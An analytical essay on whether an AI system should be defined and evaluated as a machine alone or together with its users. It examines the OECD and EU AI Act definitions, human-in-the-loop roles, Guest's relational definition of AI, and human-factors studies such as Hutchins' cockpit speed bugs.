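# Treating people and their tools together as the AI system

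## What is usually meant by an AI system and a human in the loop

An artificial intelligence (AI) system usually means a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, text, recommendations or decisions, together with the hardware and software around it. People build, use and supervise the system, but they are not part of it. Some researchers in cognitive science and in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, instead describe and test the person and the machine as one unit. One of them, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2025), goes further in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* and defines AI itself as a relationship between technology and people. Both positions are reactions to the usual definition, which has its own vocabulary and tests and is now used in law.

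### Models, benchmarks and probing

Most current AI systems are built around a model. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains the definition of an AI system agreed by the member countries of this intergovernmental economic organisation. It describes a model as a core component that a system uses to turn inputs into outputs. A large language model, for instance, is a very large set of numbers that a training program has adjusted, using a huge body of text, until the model predicts the next word well. To turn it into a chatbot, developers add a chat window, standing instructions, filters, and perhaps a search engine or a tool for running code. The same model can be used in many different systems. The word "model" refers only to the trained program, not to its users or their workplace.

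A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the questions to the model, and a program scores the replies to produce a number, such as the percentage correct. No user takes part, so nobody rephrases an unclear question, notices a wrong answer, or decides what to do with a right one. Leaving users out also makes benchmarks useful, because the same questions are easy to run again on the next model. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said that benchmarks allow quick comparison of a model with its earlier versions and its rivals. At the same workshop, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind described a review of evaluation practice that found most evaluations examined the technical artefact in isolation.

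Probing refers to two different practices. In one, a researcher gives a model a test of the kind psychologists devised for people or animals, such as a memory task or a story about a character with a mistaken belief, and infers the model's abilities from its answers. In the other, the researcher records the numbers that pass through the model's layers as it processes a sentence, and trains a small classifier to predict a property of the sentence from them, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present at that point in the model, though the model may not use it to produce its answer.

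Guest argues that psychological tests of models beg the question because they assume that a model's psychological standing is comparable to a living organism's. This objection has force when someone infers a mental faculty from a score, for example by concluding that a model understands other minds because it passed a false-belief test. It has much less force against a record of which questions a model gets right, because that record requires no assumption about minds. Applying the objection to classifiers trained on internal states would take further argument.

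### The machine-based system in law

OECD countries chose to define an "AI system" rather than "AI" because they considered a system more tangible and easier to make policy about. Their 2023 revision defines it as a "machine-based system" that, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input ...". These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, can affect physical or virtual environments. Systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

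The OECD's earlier definition referred briefly to people by describing a system's objectives as "human-defined", a term the 2023 revision removed. The OECD still holds that a system's objectives can always be traced back to a person who began its development. But it adds that when a model learns to imitate human language, the engineer may not know which objectives are implicit in the training data.

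The European Union's AI Act has nearly the same definition. Article 3(1), which appears in full on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also begins with "a machine-based system" and adds that the system is designed to run "with varying levels of autonomy". The non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the definition into seven elements, none of which is a person. "Machine" covers hardware, such as processors, memory and storage, and software, such as code, operating systems and applications.

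The definition of an AI system refers to people mainly through its requirement of autonomy, which means some independence from human involvement. This excludes systems that people operate wholly by hand, but includes a system that needs a person to type something in, as long as it then generates the output without the person controlling or exactly specifying it. The person typing is not part of the system. An organisation that uses a system under its own authority is legally defined separately, as a "deployer". Someone using a chatbot at home for private purposes is not a deployer, because the definition of that term excludes personal, non-professional use.

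Human oversight comes in through a different provision, Article 14, and only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Among the examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview are software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams, or rates people's credit when they apply for loans. Under Article 14, in the current consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be in a position to:

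- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- interpret its output correctly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- halt it, with a "stop" button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum uses. Although the Act has many provisions on what people working with an AI system should be able to do, it treats them as a safeguard that providers and deployers add to the system, which is complete without them.

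The definition in Article 3(1) has applied since 2 February 2025, but the oversight duty in Article 14 does not apply yet. A 2026 amending regulation, commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duty without changing the wording of either article. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online register of law, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU product legislation in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

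### Who is in the loop

A person in such a position is commonly, and loosely, called a "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote a typical definition they consider so vague as to be practically meaningless, which describes an approach that keeps "human input in the algorithmic decision-making process at some level". The loop was once a literal circuit. In a remotely controlled robot, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions to the motors, and engineers can extend that circuit to include a human operator. A program that scores loan applications has no comparable return path, because its decisions do not routinely flow back to the places the data came from.

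The phrase "human in the loop" is vague partly because it combines three traditions, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) distinguish in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human provides responses used for further training.

In its broadest sense, a human in the loop is anyone whose work a system needs to function properly. This includes at least three roles: the user, the supervisor who can intervene, and the worker whom the user never sees. An e-mail spam filter has all three. The Commission's guidelines use it as an example of supervised learning: people label messages as spam or not spam, and the program learns patterns from the labels and then sorts new mail.

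The user is the person who receives the mail. She checks the junk folder, moves a misfiled invoice back to the inbox, and decides whether to believe a message that the filter let through. In a company, the supervisor is the mail administrator, who can loosen the filter's threshold, release a message from quarantine, or switch the filter off. The unseen worker is the labeller, who read through the training messages before the filter went into service and whom the other two are unlikely to meet. The filter could not exist without the labeller, but it would keep running without the administrator, and its mistakes would pile up.

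*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws this distinction more strictly, using a taxonomy by Baum and Laux. A person is *in* the loop if the process yields no output without their contribution, and *on* the loop if they stand outside the normal chain of events but can prevent, change or override the output. By that standard the mail administrator is on the loop, although a company's marketing would very probably describe the role as "in the loop". Baum and Laux also ask whether the overseer judges independently or partly through the system's own representations. An administrator who reviews only the messages that the filter has flagged relies on the filter's selection, and will not find the fraud that went straight to the inbox.

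These are roles, and one person can fill several of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who uses an AI tool to help interpret scans, but also monitors it for false alarms and missed findings and overrides it where necessary. A user who presses "report spam" may also be labelling data for the next version of the spam filter. With chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own), the user is often the supervisor too. Mitchell and colleagues point out that chatbot providers tell users to check the answers, and that developers build agents that ask users for approval as they work.

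Wilson and colleagues advise readers who see the phrase "human in the loop" to ask whether the person acts during training or when a decision is made, and what effect the person has there. The role matters because a labeller's work can improve a spam filter without giving anyone the means to catch its errors. Organisations can also have a legal incentive to leave the role unclear. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's data protection law reserves certain rights for people subject to decisions made "solely" by automated processing, so an organisation that can point to a human somewhere in the process may avoid the obligations attached to those rights while disclosing little about what the human does.

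### The unit of analysis

A unit of analysis is what a study describes and measures. In a study of AI, it might be a model, a person, or the two together, and the choice can change both the result and the remedy for any problem found.

Suppose a navigation app plans 100 trips and gets the route right on 95 of them. On 15 of those 95, the spoken instruction comes too late, so the driver misses a turn and arrives late. On the other 5 trips, the route leads down a closed road, but 3 of the drivers know about the closure, go round it and arrive on time. The app's route accuracy is 95 per cent, but only 83 per cent of drivers arrive on time, 80 by following a correct route and 3 by avoiding a closed road. A developer who measures only route accuracy will work on the map, but a perfect map would raise on-time arrivals only to 85 per cent, while earlier instructions could raise them to as much as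 98 per cent. Route accuracy is the right measure for comparing two mapping programs, and on-time arrival is the right one for deciding whether to give the app to ambulance crews.

The proposal to treat people and their tools together rests on two separate claims, which writers sometimes conflate. The definitional claim, in Guest's version, is that AI is the relationship in which an artefact appears to do some of a person's cognitive labour (mental work such as calculating or remembering), so a machine with no such relationship to anyone would not be AI. The methodological claim is that, whatever AI is, researchers should describe and test the person and the machine as a pair, much as human-factors researchers treat an operator and a control room as one "joint cognitive system".

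Someone who accepts the definitional claim has a strong reason to accept the methodological one, since testing the machine alone would leave out part of the system as defined. Guest draws this conclusion and wants research to move from "probing, benchmarking" the technology in the abstract to studying what it does in interaction with people. But accepting the methodological claim does not commit anyone to the definitional one. At the National Academies workshop, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argued that a model's safety has to be analysed in the context of its users. His example was AI-written phishing e-mails, a threat that is hard to reduce without considering how users behave. He suggested measuring how much more efficient a model makes malicious actors. A researcher can do all of this and still call the model alone the AI system. A legislator could likewise keep the words "machine-based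 system" and still require tests with people.

The definitional and methodological claims need different kinds of evidence. Guest quotes the sociologist Nira Yuval-Davis as saying that "definitions have no inherent truth" and that people test them by their coherence and by their fit with common sense, practice and history. On those terms, no experiment could refute the definitional claim, but it could still fail by taking in too much, or by being useless to a regulator who has to name a product and the company answerable for it. Experiments could refute the methodological claim by showing that a model's benchmark score reliably predicts how well people do when they work with it. Tests with people would then add little but expense, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University told the same workshop that cost was already a significant barrier to evaluation.

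## Defining AI as a relationship between a person and an artefact

Guest argues that AI is a relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to perform some human cognitive labour. An artefact is any made thing that people use in a task, from an abacus to a chatbot. She concludes that all AI is human-centred, whether or not anyone designs it that way, although universities, companies and regulators use the term "human-centred AI" as if there were another kind. Guest released the argument as a preprint in July 2025 and published a revised version with the same definition in the journal *Behavioral Sciences* in April 2026. Applying the definition means first deciding whether a relationship counts as AI and then deciding how it affects the people in it.

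### The two steps

Step 1 is to decide whether the artefact relates to cognitive labour. Guest does this by imagining the artefact gone. Someone who adds two numbers on a calculator has to know which numbers and operation she needs and how to work the machine, but the calculator does the adding. Without it, she would have to add the numbers herself, which is cognitive labour, so the relationship is AI. The artefact's share of the labour can be very small.

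Guest compares the roles that people and artefacts play, not their mechanisms, so the artefact does not have to work like a mind. She also allows that an artefact may only seem to play its role. She can therefore count a chatbot and its user as an AI relationship without granting that the chatbot thinks. She lists words that often go with such relationships, such as "algorithm" and "automation" on the machine's side and "learn" and "reason" on the human side, but she warns that these words alone are not enough to tell whether a relationship counts as AI.

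Because step 1 admits so much, the sorting happens in step 2, where Guest distinguishes the replacement, enhancement and displacement of human cognitive labour. In the preprint, Guest gives typical values for each type:

| | Replacement | Enhancement | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | neutral | beneficial | harmful |
| Effect on cognition | unaffected | reskilling | deskilling |
| Labour obfuscation | minimal | possible | maximal |
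| Human equivalence | worse or same | different | no |
| Human in the loop | rare | possible | common |
| Human input | transparent | transparent | opaque |
| Desired output | specified | formal | unspecified |

Valence is whether the relationship is good or bad for people. The effect on cognition is whether they keep, gain or lose a mental skill. Labour obfuscation is how far the arrangement hides other people's work, and human equivalence is how the artefact compares with a person doing the same job. The last two rows cover how clear the user's required input is and how precisely people can state and check the result she wants. Guest adds that the three types can overlap and that the values are typical, not required.

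### One calculator, two verdicts

Guest's main example is a child who can read numerals and the plus sign and can work a calculator, but has not yet learned to add. The answer to step 1 is yes, as it is for anyone who adds on a calculator. In step 2, Guest classes the relationship as mostly displacement. The calculator lets the child avoid learning first the sums of numbers under ten and then the rules for adding larger ones. This is why, she says, schools keep calculators from children who lack basic numeracy. "Deskilling" is a slightly odd word for this harm, since the child has no skill to lose and instead never develops one.

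The child's inability to add matters when a sum has too many digits for the calculator. An eight-digit display can only show numbers up to 99,999,999, so the sum of 60,000,000 and 70,000,000 does not fit. An adult can add 60 and 70 and put the six zeros back. The child needs help from somebody who can add, and Guest thinks the arrangement is likely to hide that person's work. For the same reason, she denies that the calculator alone is equivalent to a human who can add.

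An adult who learned arithmetic long ago gets her answers faster with the same calculator and loses none, or almost none, of her existing skills. Guest concedes in a footnote that long division may fade, but says that we tolerate this, and she does not regard the relationship as harmful. The keys, the sum and the answer are the same as they were for the child, and in both cases nobody else has to do anything except perhaps change the batteries. Guest judges the two cases differently because the adult could already add and the child could not. She could not have reached either judgement by testing the calculator alone. The judgement can also change over time, since the child may learn to add and keep the calculator.

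### The abacus, the alarm clock, the camera and the essay

Guest pairs each of her other artefacts with a human capacity or an older way of doing the job. These are her entries for five of the pairs, from the preprint's tables. In each entry, the valence follows the label.

| | Abacus and mental arithmetic | Calculator and numerate adult | Alarm clock and knocker-upper | Camera and human vision | Language model and essay writing |
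|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | enhancement | replacement | replacement | enhancement | displacement |
| Effect on cognition | reskilling | unaffected | reskilling | unaffected | deskilling |
| Labour obfuscation | none | moderate | minimal | moderate | maximal |
| Human equivalence | same | better | worse or same | different or better | worse |
| Human in the loop | abacist | none | none | user | data, programmers, sweatshop workers |
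| Human input | full-blown cognition | function, numbers | current time, ring time, energy source | framing, memory or film, energy source | prompts |
| Desired output | result of calculation | result of calculation | user awake | persistent image or video | essay matching prompt |

An abacus does nothing without a skilled user, and it is only a decoration to someone who has forgotten how to move the beads. Learning to use one gives a person a new skill, and Guest cites several studies and reviews as evidence that abacus training also improves mental arithmetic.

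A knocker-upper was a person who woke other people for work. Guest's example is Mary Smith, who was photographed in 1931 waking dockers in Limehouse, London, with a peashooter. The alarm clock took over all of her work except making sure that people got up. Guest counts the camera as enhancement because photographs help people remember, though it doesn't change the user's eyesight and the user still has to frame the scene.

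Essay writing with a language model differs from the other pairs on almost every row. The user supplies a prompt and gets an essay without practising how to write one. They may not be able to tell whether it is what they wanted, and they do not see the people whose writing and labelling went into the model. Guest reports no new data, so her entries are judgements based on other people's work. The entry "Worse" is the most doubtful, because it depends on the essay, the model and how well the user would have written without help.

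### Why a saw is different

Guest contrasts chatbots with a saw, which she treats as a tool but not as AI. Someone cutting wood with it does visible physical and mental work, often more than the saw's maker did. A chatbot's user, in Guest's account, contributes only the prompt.

This does not explain why a saw falls outside the definition, though it may be a good reason to prefer saws to chatbots. An abacus user also does most of the work in plain view, and Guest counts the abacus. Step 1 explains the exclusion better. A carpenter needs a saw to cut a plank, but she does all the thinking herself when she measures, judges the angle and decides where to stop, so the saw alone fails step 1. A mitre box, a slotted guide that holds the blade at 45 degrees, passes because she no longer has to judge the angle.

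Guest also borrows an anthropological distinction between tools, which individuals or small groups make for particular occasions, and technology, which comes from large systems of extraction, production and distribution. This distinction does not determine what counts as AI either, since she says an abacus can be a tool and still have a relationship with human cognition.

### What counts as AI under the definition

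Old and simple devices count as AI under this definition. Guest wants the history of AI to include the abacus, astrolabes, sextants and the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared machine that modelled the heavens. The EU's definition excludes anything that people operate wholly by hand, so an abacus could not qualify.

Under this definition, an artefact doesn't have to be new or a neural network to count as AI. A chess program counts whether or not it is cutting-edge, and so does an older symbolic program, which follows explicit rules. Guest points out that symbolic programs were the standard case of AI until recently. Her definition doesn't have to change every few years, unlike one based on whatever the industry is currently selling.

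The verdict also applies to a use rather than a product. We can't say whether calculators are harmful without knowing who is using them and what for. This works for a school, which can ban calculators in one year and hand them out in another without contradicting itself. It works less well for a regulator of products, although the law is already based on uses to some extent. The AI Act's high-risk list includes purposes, and the same model could serve several of them or none.

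### Breadth

A definition of AI that includes the abacus also includes the shopping list, which people use instead of remembering, and the ruler, which they use instead of guessing lengths. Guest's tables include a garment factory (a "sweatshop" in the journal version) because it takes over the skilled work of tailors and seamstresses. If all of these are AI, we learn nothing about a hospital by hearing that it uses AI.

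The linguist Emily Bender is just as critical of the industry's use of the term, but in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) she declines to define it. She argues that definitions that do not concern specific technologies tend to fail because they rely on an unclear idea of human intelligence or on a vague likeness to people. Guest's definition avoids the likeness, since it concerns only the part an artefact plays. But it still raises Bender's question of what counts as something people can do, which for Guest becomes the question of what counts as cognitive labour. Guest says the thermostat deskilled nobody, because people can still feel whether a room is too cold, but it is not obvious that feeling cold was ever labour.

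Guest can reply that step 1 is broad on purpose. She calls it "deflation" and relies on step 2 to tell the cases apart. Many useful words are broad in this way. "Chemical", for example, covers both water and nerve gas, and toxicologists determine which chemicals are dangerous. Step 1 also seems to exclude some devices, such as heart pacemakers, which contain sophisticated electronics but time heartbeats, a task that was never anybody's mental work.

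That reply is a better defence of the category than of the name "AI". Historians and cognitive scientists have good reason to study shopping lists, sextants and chatbots together, but they could call them all cognitive aids and keep "AI" for what most people mean by it. Guest's definition fits the history of calculating devices well. It fits common practice, which she also accepts as a test, less well, because few people would count a shopping list as AI but not a pacemaker.

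### Good and bad in the labels

Guest defines displacement as the harmful type, so no study could find a harmless case of it. A researcher who shows that students have stopped writing essays unaided, and calls this displacement, assumes that they are worse off without having shown it. Guest's footnote on long division shows that losing a skill need not do much harm. If adults can no longer do long division and nobody minds, the calculator has still deskilled them, but none of Guest's three columns describes that case.

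The labels also don't specify who is better or worse off. The alarm clock put knocker-uppers, who were paid to wake people, out of work, just as the electronic computer replaced people who did calculations for a living. Yet Guest labels the alarm clock neutral and the electronic computer harmful. She seems to be considering the effect on sleepers in the first case and on workers in the second. If the same standard applies to both, the lost work of knocker-uppers such as Mary Smith should count too.

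In Guest's defence, many good words both describe and judge. Doctors can measure "malnutrition", for example, by weighing a child and testing her blood, without debating whether hunger is bad. Similarly, for the row on effect on cognition, a researcher can measure whether people lose a skill before anyone argues about whether the loss matters. Because the types can overlap, Guest's method also allows the table to be filled in twice, once for the sleeper and once for the knocker-upper, though she does not do this.

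### The adult's calculator and the empty loop

Guest is inconsistent about the adult with the calculator. She says in her prose that the relationship is likely enhancement, but labels it replacement in the preprint's table. She later calls it "overall neutral" because the calculator offers no new skills. The journal version keeps both remarks. The alarm clock and the camera do not match their columns either. Replacement typically leaves cognition unaffected, but her entry for the alarm clock is "reskilling". Enhancement typically brings reskilling, but her entry for the camera is "unaffected".

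Guest's caveat that the types overlap and the values are only typical mostly resolves this. The adult calculates faster, which is a benefit, and has the same skills as before, which is neutral, so either label is defensible. But she gives no rule for weighing one row against another, so two careful people could label the same use differently without either making a mistake. This matters little for a calculator, but if a hospital wanted to know whether a diagnostic program enhances or displaces its doctors' judgement, people would be disputing the label itself. In that case, the rows would be more useful as a checklist of things to find out.

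Guest lists the human in the loop as "none" for the calculator and the alarm clock, yet she ends the paper by insisting that no machine can do without one and that none ever will. The best way to reconcile these claims is to apply a distinction she draws when discussing the camera. The user is present in every AI relationship, whereas by "human-in-the-loop" she means other people whose labour the system needs. Somebody built the alarm clock and somebody sets it, but nobody else is at work when it rings. "None" can then mean that nobody besides the user contributes while the device is running, and the closing claim can mean that every machine depends on people somewhere, if only to make it and to decide to switch it on.

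Her table applies that distinction inconsistently, because it lists the human in the loop as the abacist for the abacus and the user for the camera. If users count there, they should also count for the calculator and the alarm clock. "User only" would be a better entry than "none" and would remove the contradiction, but it would also make the closing claim less striking. Every machine needs somebody to build it and want its output, and that doesn't show how much work people still do once it is running.

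### Language models as displacement throughout

Guest recommends looking at harms case by case, but she classes language models, image generators and chatbots as displacement, harmful and deskilling "in every case". By her own reasoning about the calculator, the classification should depend on the user. A student who has a model write an essay meant to teach her to write is like the child who cannot add. A journalist who writes her own article and asks a model to check it for mistakes is much closer to the numerate adult, and she contributes far more than a prompt.

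The table still holds if it is read narrowly, as covering only the uses it names. Guest compares a language model with essay writing, an image generator with an artist and a chatbot with companionship, and the journalist's use is not among these. Some rows also stay the same whoever the user is. The people who labelled the training data did so on the same terms whether a student or a journalist types the prompt, so the arrangement hides as much labour in both cases. One use could therefore benefit the writer while relying on harm to workers she never sees, which a single label cannot describe.

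Unlike a calculation, an essay also has no formally correct answer, so even a skilled writer has to read it closely to know whether it is good enough. But some language model output is as verifiable as a sum, such as a mathematical proof written in a form that a computer can check.

Guest presents a dilemma about chatbots as companions. If lonely users know that a chatbot is not a person, as players know that video game characters are not people, they will gain little or nothing from it. If they do take it for a person, something worse has gone wrong. The first half of the dilemma is weak, because people take comfort from novels while knowing that the characters do not exist. Finding out whether chatbots comfort anyone in that way, and for how long, requires studying users.

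Guest goes well beyond the narrow reading when she writes that users contribute only input, and that in all three relationships people give up what makes humans special. But one study she cites for the harm to learning covers only high-school mathematics, and its published title attributes the harm to generative AI "without guardrails", which leaves open the possibility that a different design would have a different result. Her method can support a conclusion of displacement for the student's essay, but to reach one about language models in general, she would need to apply it to many other uses, which she has not done.

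### Where the definition came from

The definition grew out of earlier work by Guest and others at Radboud University in the Netherlands. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) listed existing meanings of "AI", but did not include a relationship between a person and an artefact. The meanings it listed were an idea, a kind of system, a field of study, a history of practices, and a department with "AI" in its name. Under "idea", it included the ideology that machines can replace humans, and a label that helps to sell products and win funding.

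"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" argues for returning to an older use of AI, common when cognitive science began, in which researchers used computational ideas to build theories of how people think. It rejects "makeism", the belief that it is possible to build cognition and that building it is enough to explain it. The paper presents a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow disproportionately as situations become more complex. It concludes that any system built in the near future would be a "decoy" that only looks like a mind. However, the proof covers patterns of behaviour in general, and actual human behaviour may have regularities that make it easier to learn, so the proof does not settle how closely real systems can approximate it.

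Two parts of Guest's definition, the stress on appearance and the hidden worker, already appear in the 2024 paper by van Rooij and colleagues, who argued that AI can stand in for workers only through a steep increase in hidden, poorly paid labour. Guest cites the paper with "cf." ("compare") where she first states her definition, which suggests that it influenced the definition but did not supply the wording. The definition also does not depend on the paper's proof, because it counts a calculator's relationship with its user as AI even though the calculator adds perfectly well.

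Guest had already used the term "displacement" in work with two colleagues on machines that take over women's jobs. Guest's opening claim is also close to a criticism Ryan (2024) had made in *We're only human after all*, that advocates of human-centred AI wrongly assume humans are not already at the centre of AI.

Early responses to her paper have repeated the idea more than tested it. Gaskell (2026) summarised it approvingly in a blog post, agreeing that people should stop treating the human in the machine as a ghost. In *Centering Humans with Technology* (2026), an episode of the podcast Science In Between, the hosts discussed it as a framework for examining human-centred technology.

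Van Rooij and Guest have since turned to their own discipline, complaining in a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* that AI researchers have a history of mistaking artefacts for theories of cognition, or even for minds. In a Radboud University news item about that work, Guest warns that scientists who leave theoretical work to AI risk "deskilling future scientists". Her calculator example suggests that the risk is greatest for doctoral students who have never built a theory, since they are more like the child in that example than the adult, unlike professors who have built several.

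## Why cognitive science and human factors study people and instruments as one system

Guest's definition of AI includes the relationship between a person and an artefact. Other researchers had studied the two together since the 1960s for a more practical reason. They wanted to know why a job goes well or badly, and they couldn't explain it from the person's abilities or the machine's alone.

In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals and computers would do the routine work that comes before a decision. He had recorded how he spent his working day and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for instance by plotting graphs so that he could compare them. Two years later, in "Augmenting Human Intellect", the engineer Douglas Engelbart described the system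 to improve as a trained person together with their language, artefacts and methods. To show how much the artefact matters, he tied a pencil to a brick, which slowed people's writing.

The diary and the brick provide little evidence by themselves, but two later research traditions studied people and their tools in detail. Distributed cognition, which came out of cognitive science and anthropology, studies remembering, calculating and deciding as processes spread over people and artefacts. The study of joint cognitive systems, which came out of human factors, treats people and machines as one system because they pursue a task together.

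### How a crew handles its landing speeds

The best-known study in distributed cognition, *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995), traces how a few numbers move through the cockpit of an MD-80, a mid-sized airliner. Edwin Hutchins drew on airline manuals, recordings of crews in simulators and his observations from more than 100 flights.

An airliner's wings suit fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends slats at the front of the wings and flaps at the back, in stages. At each stage there is a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight, and below it the aircraft comes too close to a stall, in which the wings no longer hold it up. Extending everything early would avoid that danger but strain the flaps and slats, so the crew has to match each stage to the right speed fairly exactly. They do it like this:

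1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is little else to do, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight on the fuel panel. It might be 121,600 pounds.
2. That pilot opens a booklet of speed cards at the one for 122,000 pounds and props it where both pilots can see it. The card gives 227 knots as the minimum with the wings clean, 177 with the slats out, 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and 128 as the landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees. Crews of many older aircraft look the speeds up in a table and write them on a plastic card in grease pencil, but the MD-80's cards come with the speeds already printed.
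3. The same pilot reads the speeds aloud and the flying pilot repeats them. Each of them slides four small pointers, called speed bugs, around the rim of their own airspeed dial to mark those speeds. A fifth pointer inside the dial, the orange "salmon bug", marks the target speed.
4. As the aircraft slows, the needle moves round towards the first bug. The flying pilot calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot checks that the speed suits it and moves the flap handle to the matching label.
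5. On the final approach, both pilots compare their bugs with the card and with each other's dial, and confirm aloud that they have done so.
6. At 500 feet above the airfield, the pilot who is not flying calls out how far the speed is from the target ("plus four" means four knots fast). After the crew has set the final flaps, that pilot also calls out any deviation of more than five knots.

Hutchins calls this whole process the cockpit's memory, because the crew makes a record, keeps it, and uses it ten or fifteen minutes later to decide what to do. He asks nearly the same questions about the cockpit that cognitive scientists ask about a single mind, such as where the information is and how it changes form. One advantage of studying the cockpit is that an observer can see most of the answers, but would have to infer what is in a pilot's head.

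### What a study of one pilot would miss

Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call a speed bug, a marker on the airspeed dial, a memory aid, because it reduces how much memory the task needs without improving the pilot's memory. Without the bugs, a pilot would have to recall a number, read the scale and compare the two, whereas with them the pilot looks to see whether the needle has reached a mark. A psychologist who tested pilots on their recall of the speeds would be measuring the wrong thing and could find no benefit from the bugs.

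The pilots don't calculate the speeds either. They find the plane's weight on a card that lists the speeds for it. The bugs also let the crew do this work in a quiet period and use the result in a busy one, and they stay in place through an interruption that might make a pilot forget a number. Later, while the flying pilot watches the runway, the other pilot describes the needle's position aloud in a few words.

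One of the tricks Hutchins describes was never part of the design. The base of the salmon bug is about ten knots wide on the relevant part of the scale, so a pilot can check that the speed is within five knots of the target by seeing whether the needle points at any part of the bug, without doing the subtraction. An engineer who wrote the specifications for a similar instrument on the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specifications did not include the width of the base.

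Studying the whole cockpit is most useful for showing which mistakes the crew can catch. If one pilot sets a speed bug wrongly, comparing the two airspeed dials will reveal it. But if the pilot opens the booklet to the wrong card, both pilots set the same wrong speeds, and the card and both dials agree. To catch that mistake, someone has to compare the weight on the card with the weight on the fuel panel, which is easy because crews normally post the card a few inches below the panel. Testing either pilot's memory or the accuracy of the dials would not reveal this weakness or how to correct it.

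Hutchins calls his account somewhat stylised, and it demonstrates a method more than it tests one. He does not count errors or compare crews with and without speed bugs. He never saw a crew fail to set the speeds on any of his flights, although he notes that crews occasionally do and that it can kill people. He also keeps individual psychology in his account, because a pilot still has to hold a number in mind long enough to set a bug. Swapping two digits is probably the most common slip in reading from the card.

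A case from spaceflight suggests that people can miss an important change when a display gives them the right numbers without this kind of help. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes the explosion of an oxygen tank on Apollo 13. The pressure in the tank rose from 996 to 1,008 pounds per square inch in one second and was down to 19 three seconds later. The figures were on the controllers' screens, among many others, but none of the three people who might have noticed them did. The book recommends displays that set each value beside related ones and make changes and departures from the expected course stand out. An airspeed dial with its bugs set does this, since a pilot can see the needle approaching a limit without reading a number.

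### Acting together on a task

While Hutchins was extending the methods of cognitive science to a larger unit, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods had arrived at much the same unit through industrial control rooms, and they had less respect for those methods. In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods (1985) credits the idea of a single system made of human and artificial parts to a paper he and Hollnagel published in 1983. He defines a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and change what it does. People are the obvious example, but in a joint cognitive system a person and a machine do this together.

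By 2005 the definition had become broader. *Cognitive systems* (Bade, 2008), a review of two books by Hollnagel and Woods, quotes them as defining a cognitive system by its ability to change its behaviour based on experience "so as to achieve specific anti-entropic ends". "Anti-entropic" roughly means keeping order where there would otherwise be disorder, as operators do when they hold a chemical plant at a steady temperature. The newer definition no longer requires self-knowledge and is based only on what the system achieves, so it can cover an organisation or even a set of machines. Hollnagel and Woods say that it makes practical sense to describe such systems as having a purpose, but that the purpose is often just that of the people in them.

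Bade also reports that Hollnagel had been criticising the information-processing view of the mind since the 1970s, and that the theory of joint cognitive systems was largely a response to that view's limits. In the book, people actively search for information rather than only responding to what a machine presents. Hutchins, however, kept the language of representations and processing. The two traditions chose the same kind of unit despite this disagreement, which counts in the unit's favour because the choice does not depend on one theory of how people think.

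According to Bade, Hollnagel and Woods characterise a joint system by "co-agency" rather than interaction. Research on interaction examines what passes between a person and a machine, such as whether the labels are legible or how many clicks a command takes. To study co-agency, a researcher looks at what the two are doing together to a third thing, such as an aircraft or a patient, and whether they have it under control.

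The difference is easiest to see in what *Behind Human Error* calls a mode error. In the 1992 air accident near Strasbourg, a pilot appears to have entered "33" to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The automation was in a different mode and processed it as 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent. Testing the pilot's typing or the computer's arithmetic would have found no fault, because the entry was correct for the mode the pilot apparently intended and the computer carried it out correctly for the mode it was in.

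Hollnagel and Woods also distinguish two positions a machine can occupy between a person and her work. It can amplify what she does, as a telescope extends eyesight, so that she still deals with the world through it. Or it can interpret the world for her, so that she deals with the machine's account instead. They worry about the second position because she may then understand no more than the display shows, and they expect people to slide into it as computers become more sophisticated. A doctor who uses a computer to search a patient's notes is in the first position, and one who reads only a computer's summary of them is in the second. I don't think the second is always worse, since a good summary can be better than an exhausted doctor's own reading of 400 pages, but it does leave her with less to check the machine against.

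### Where the system ends

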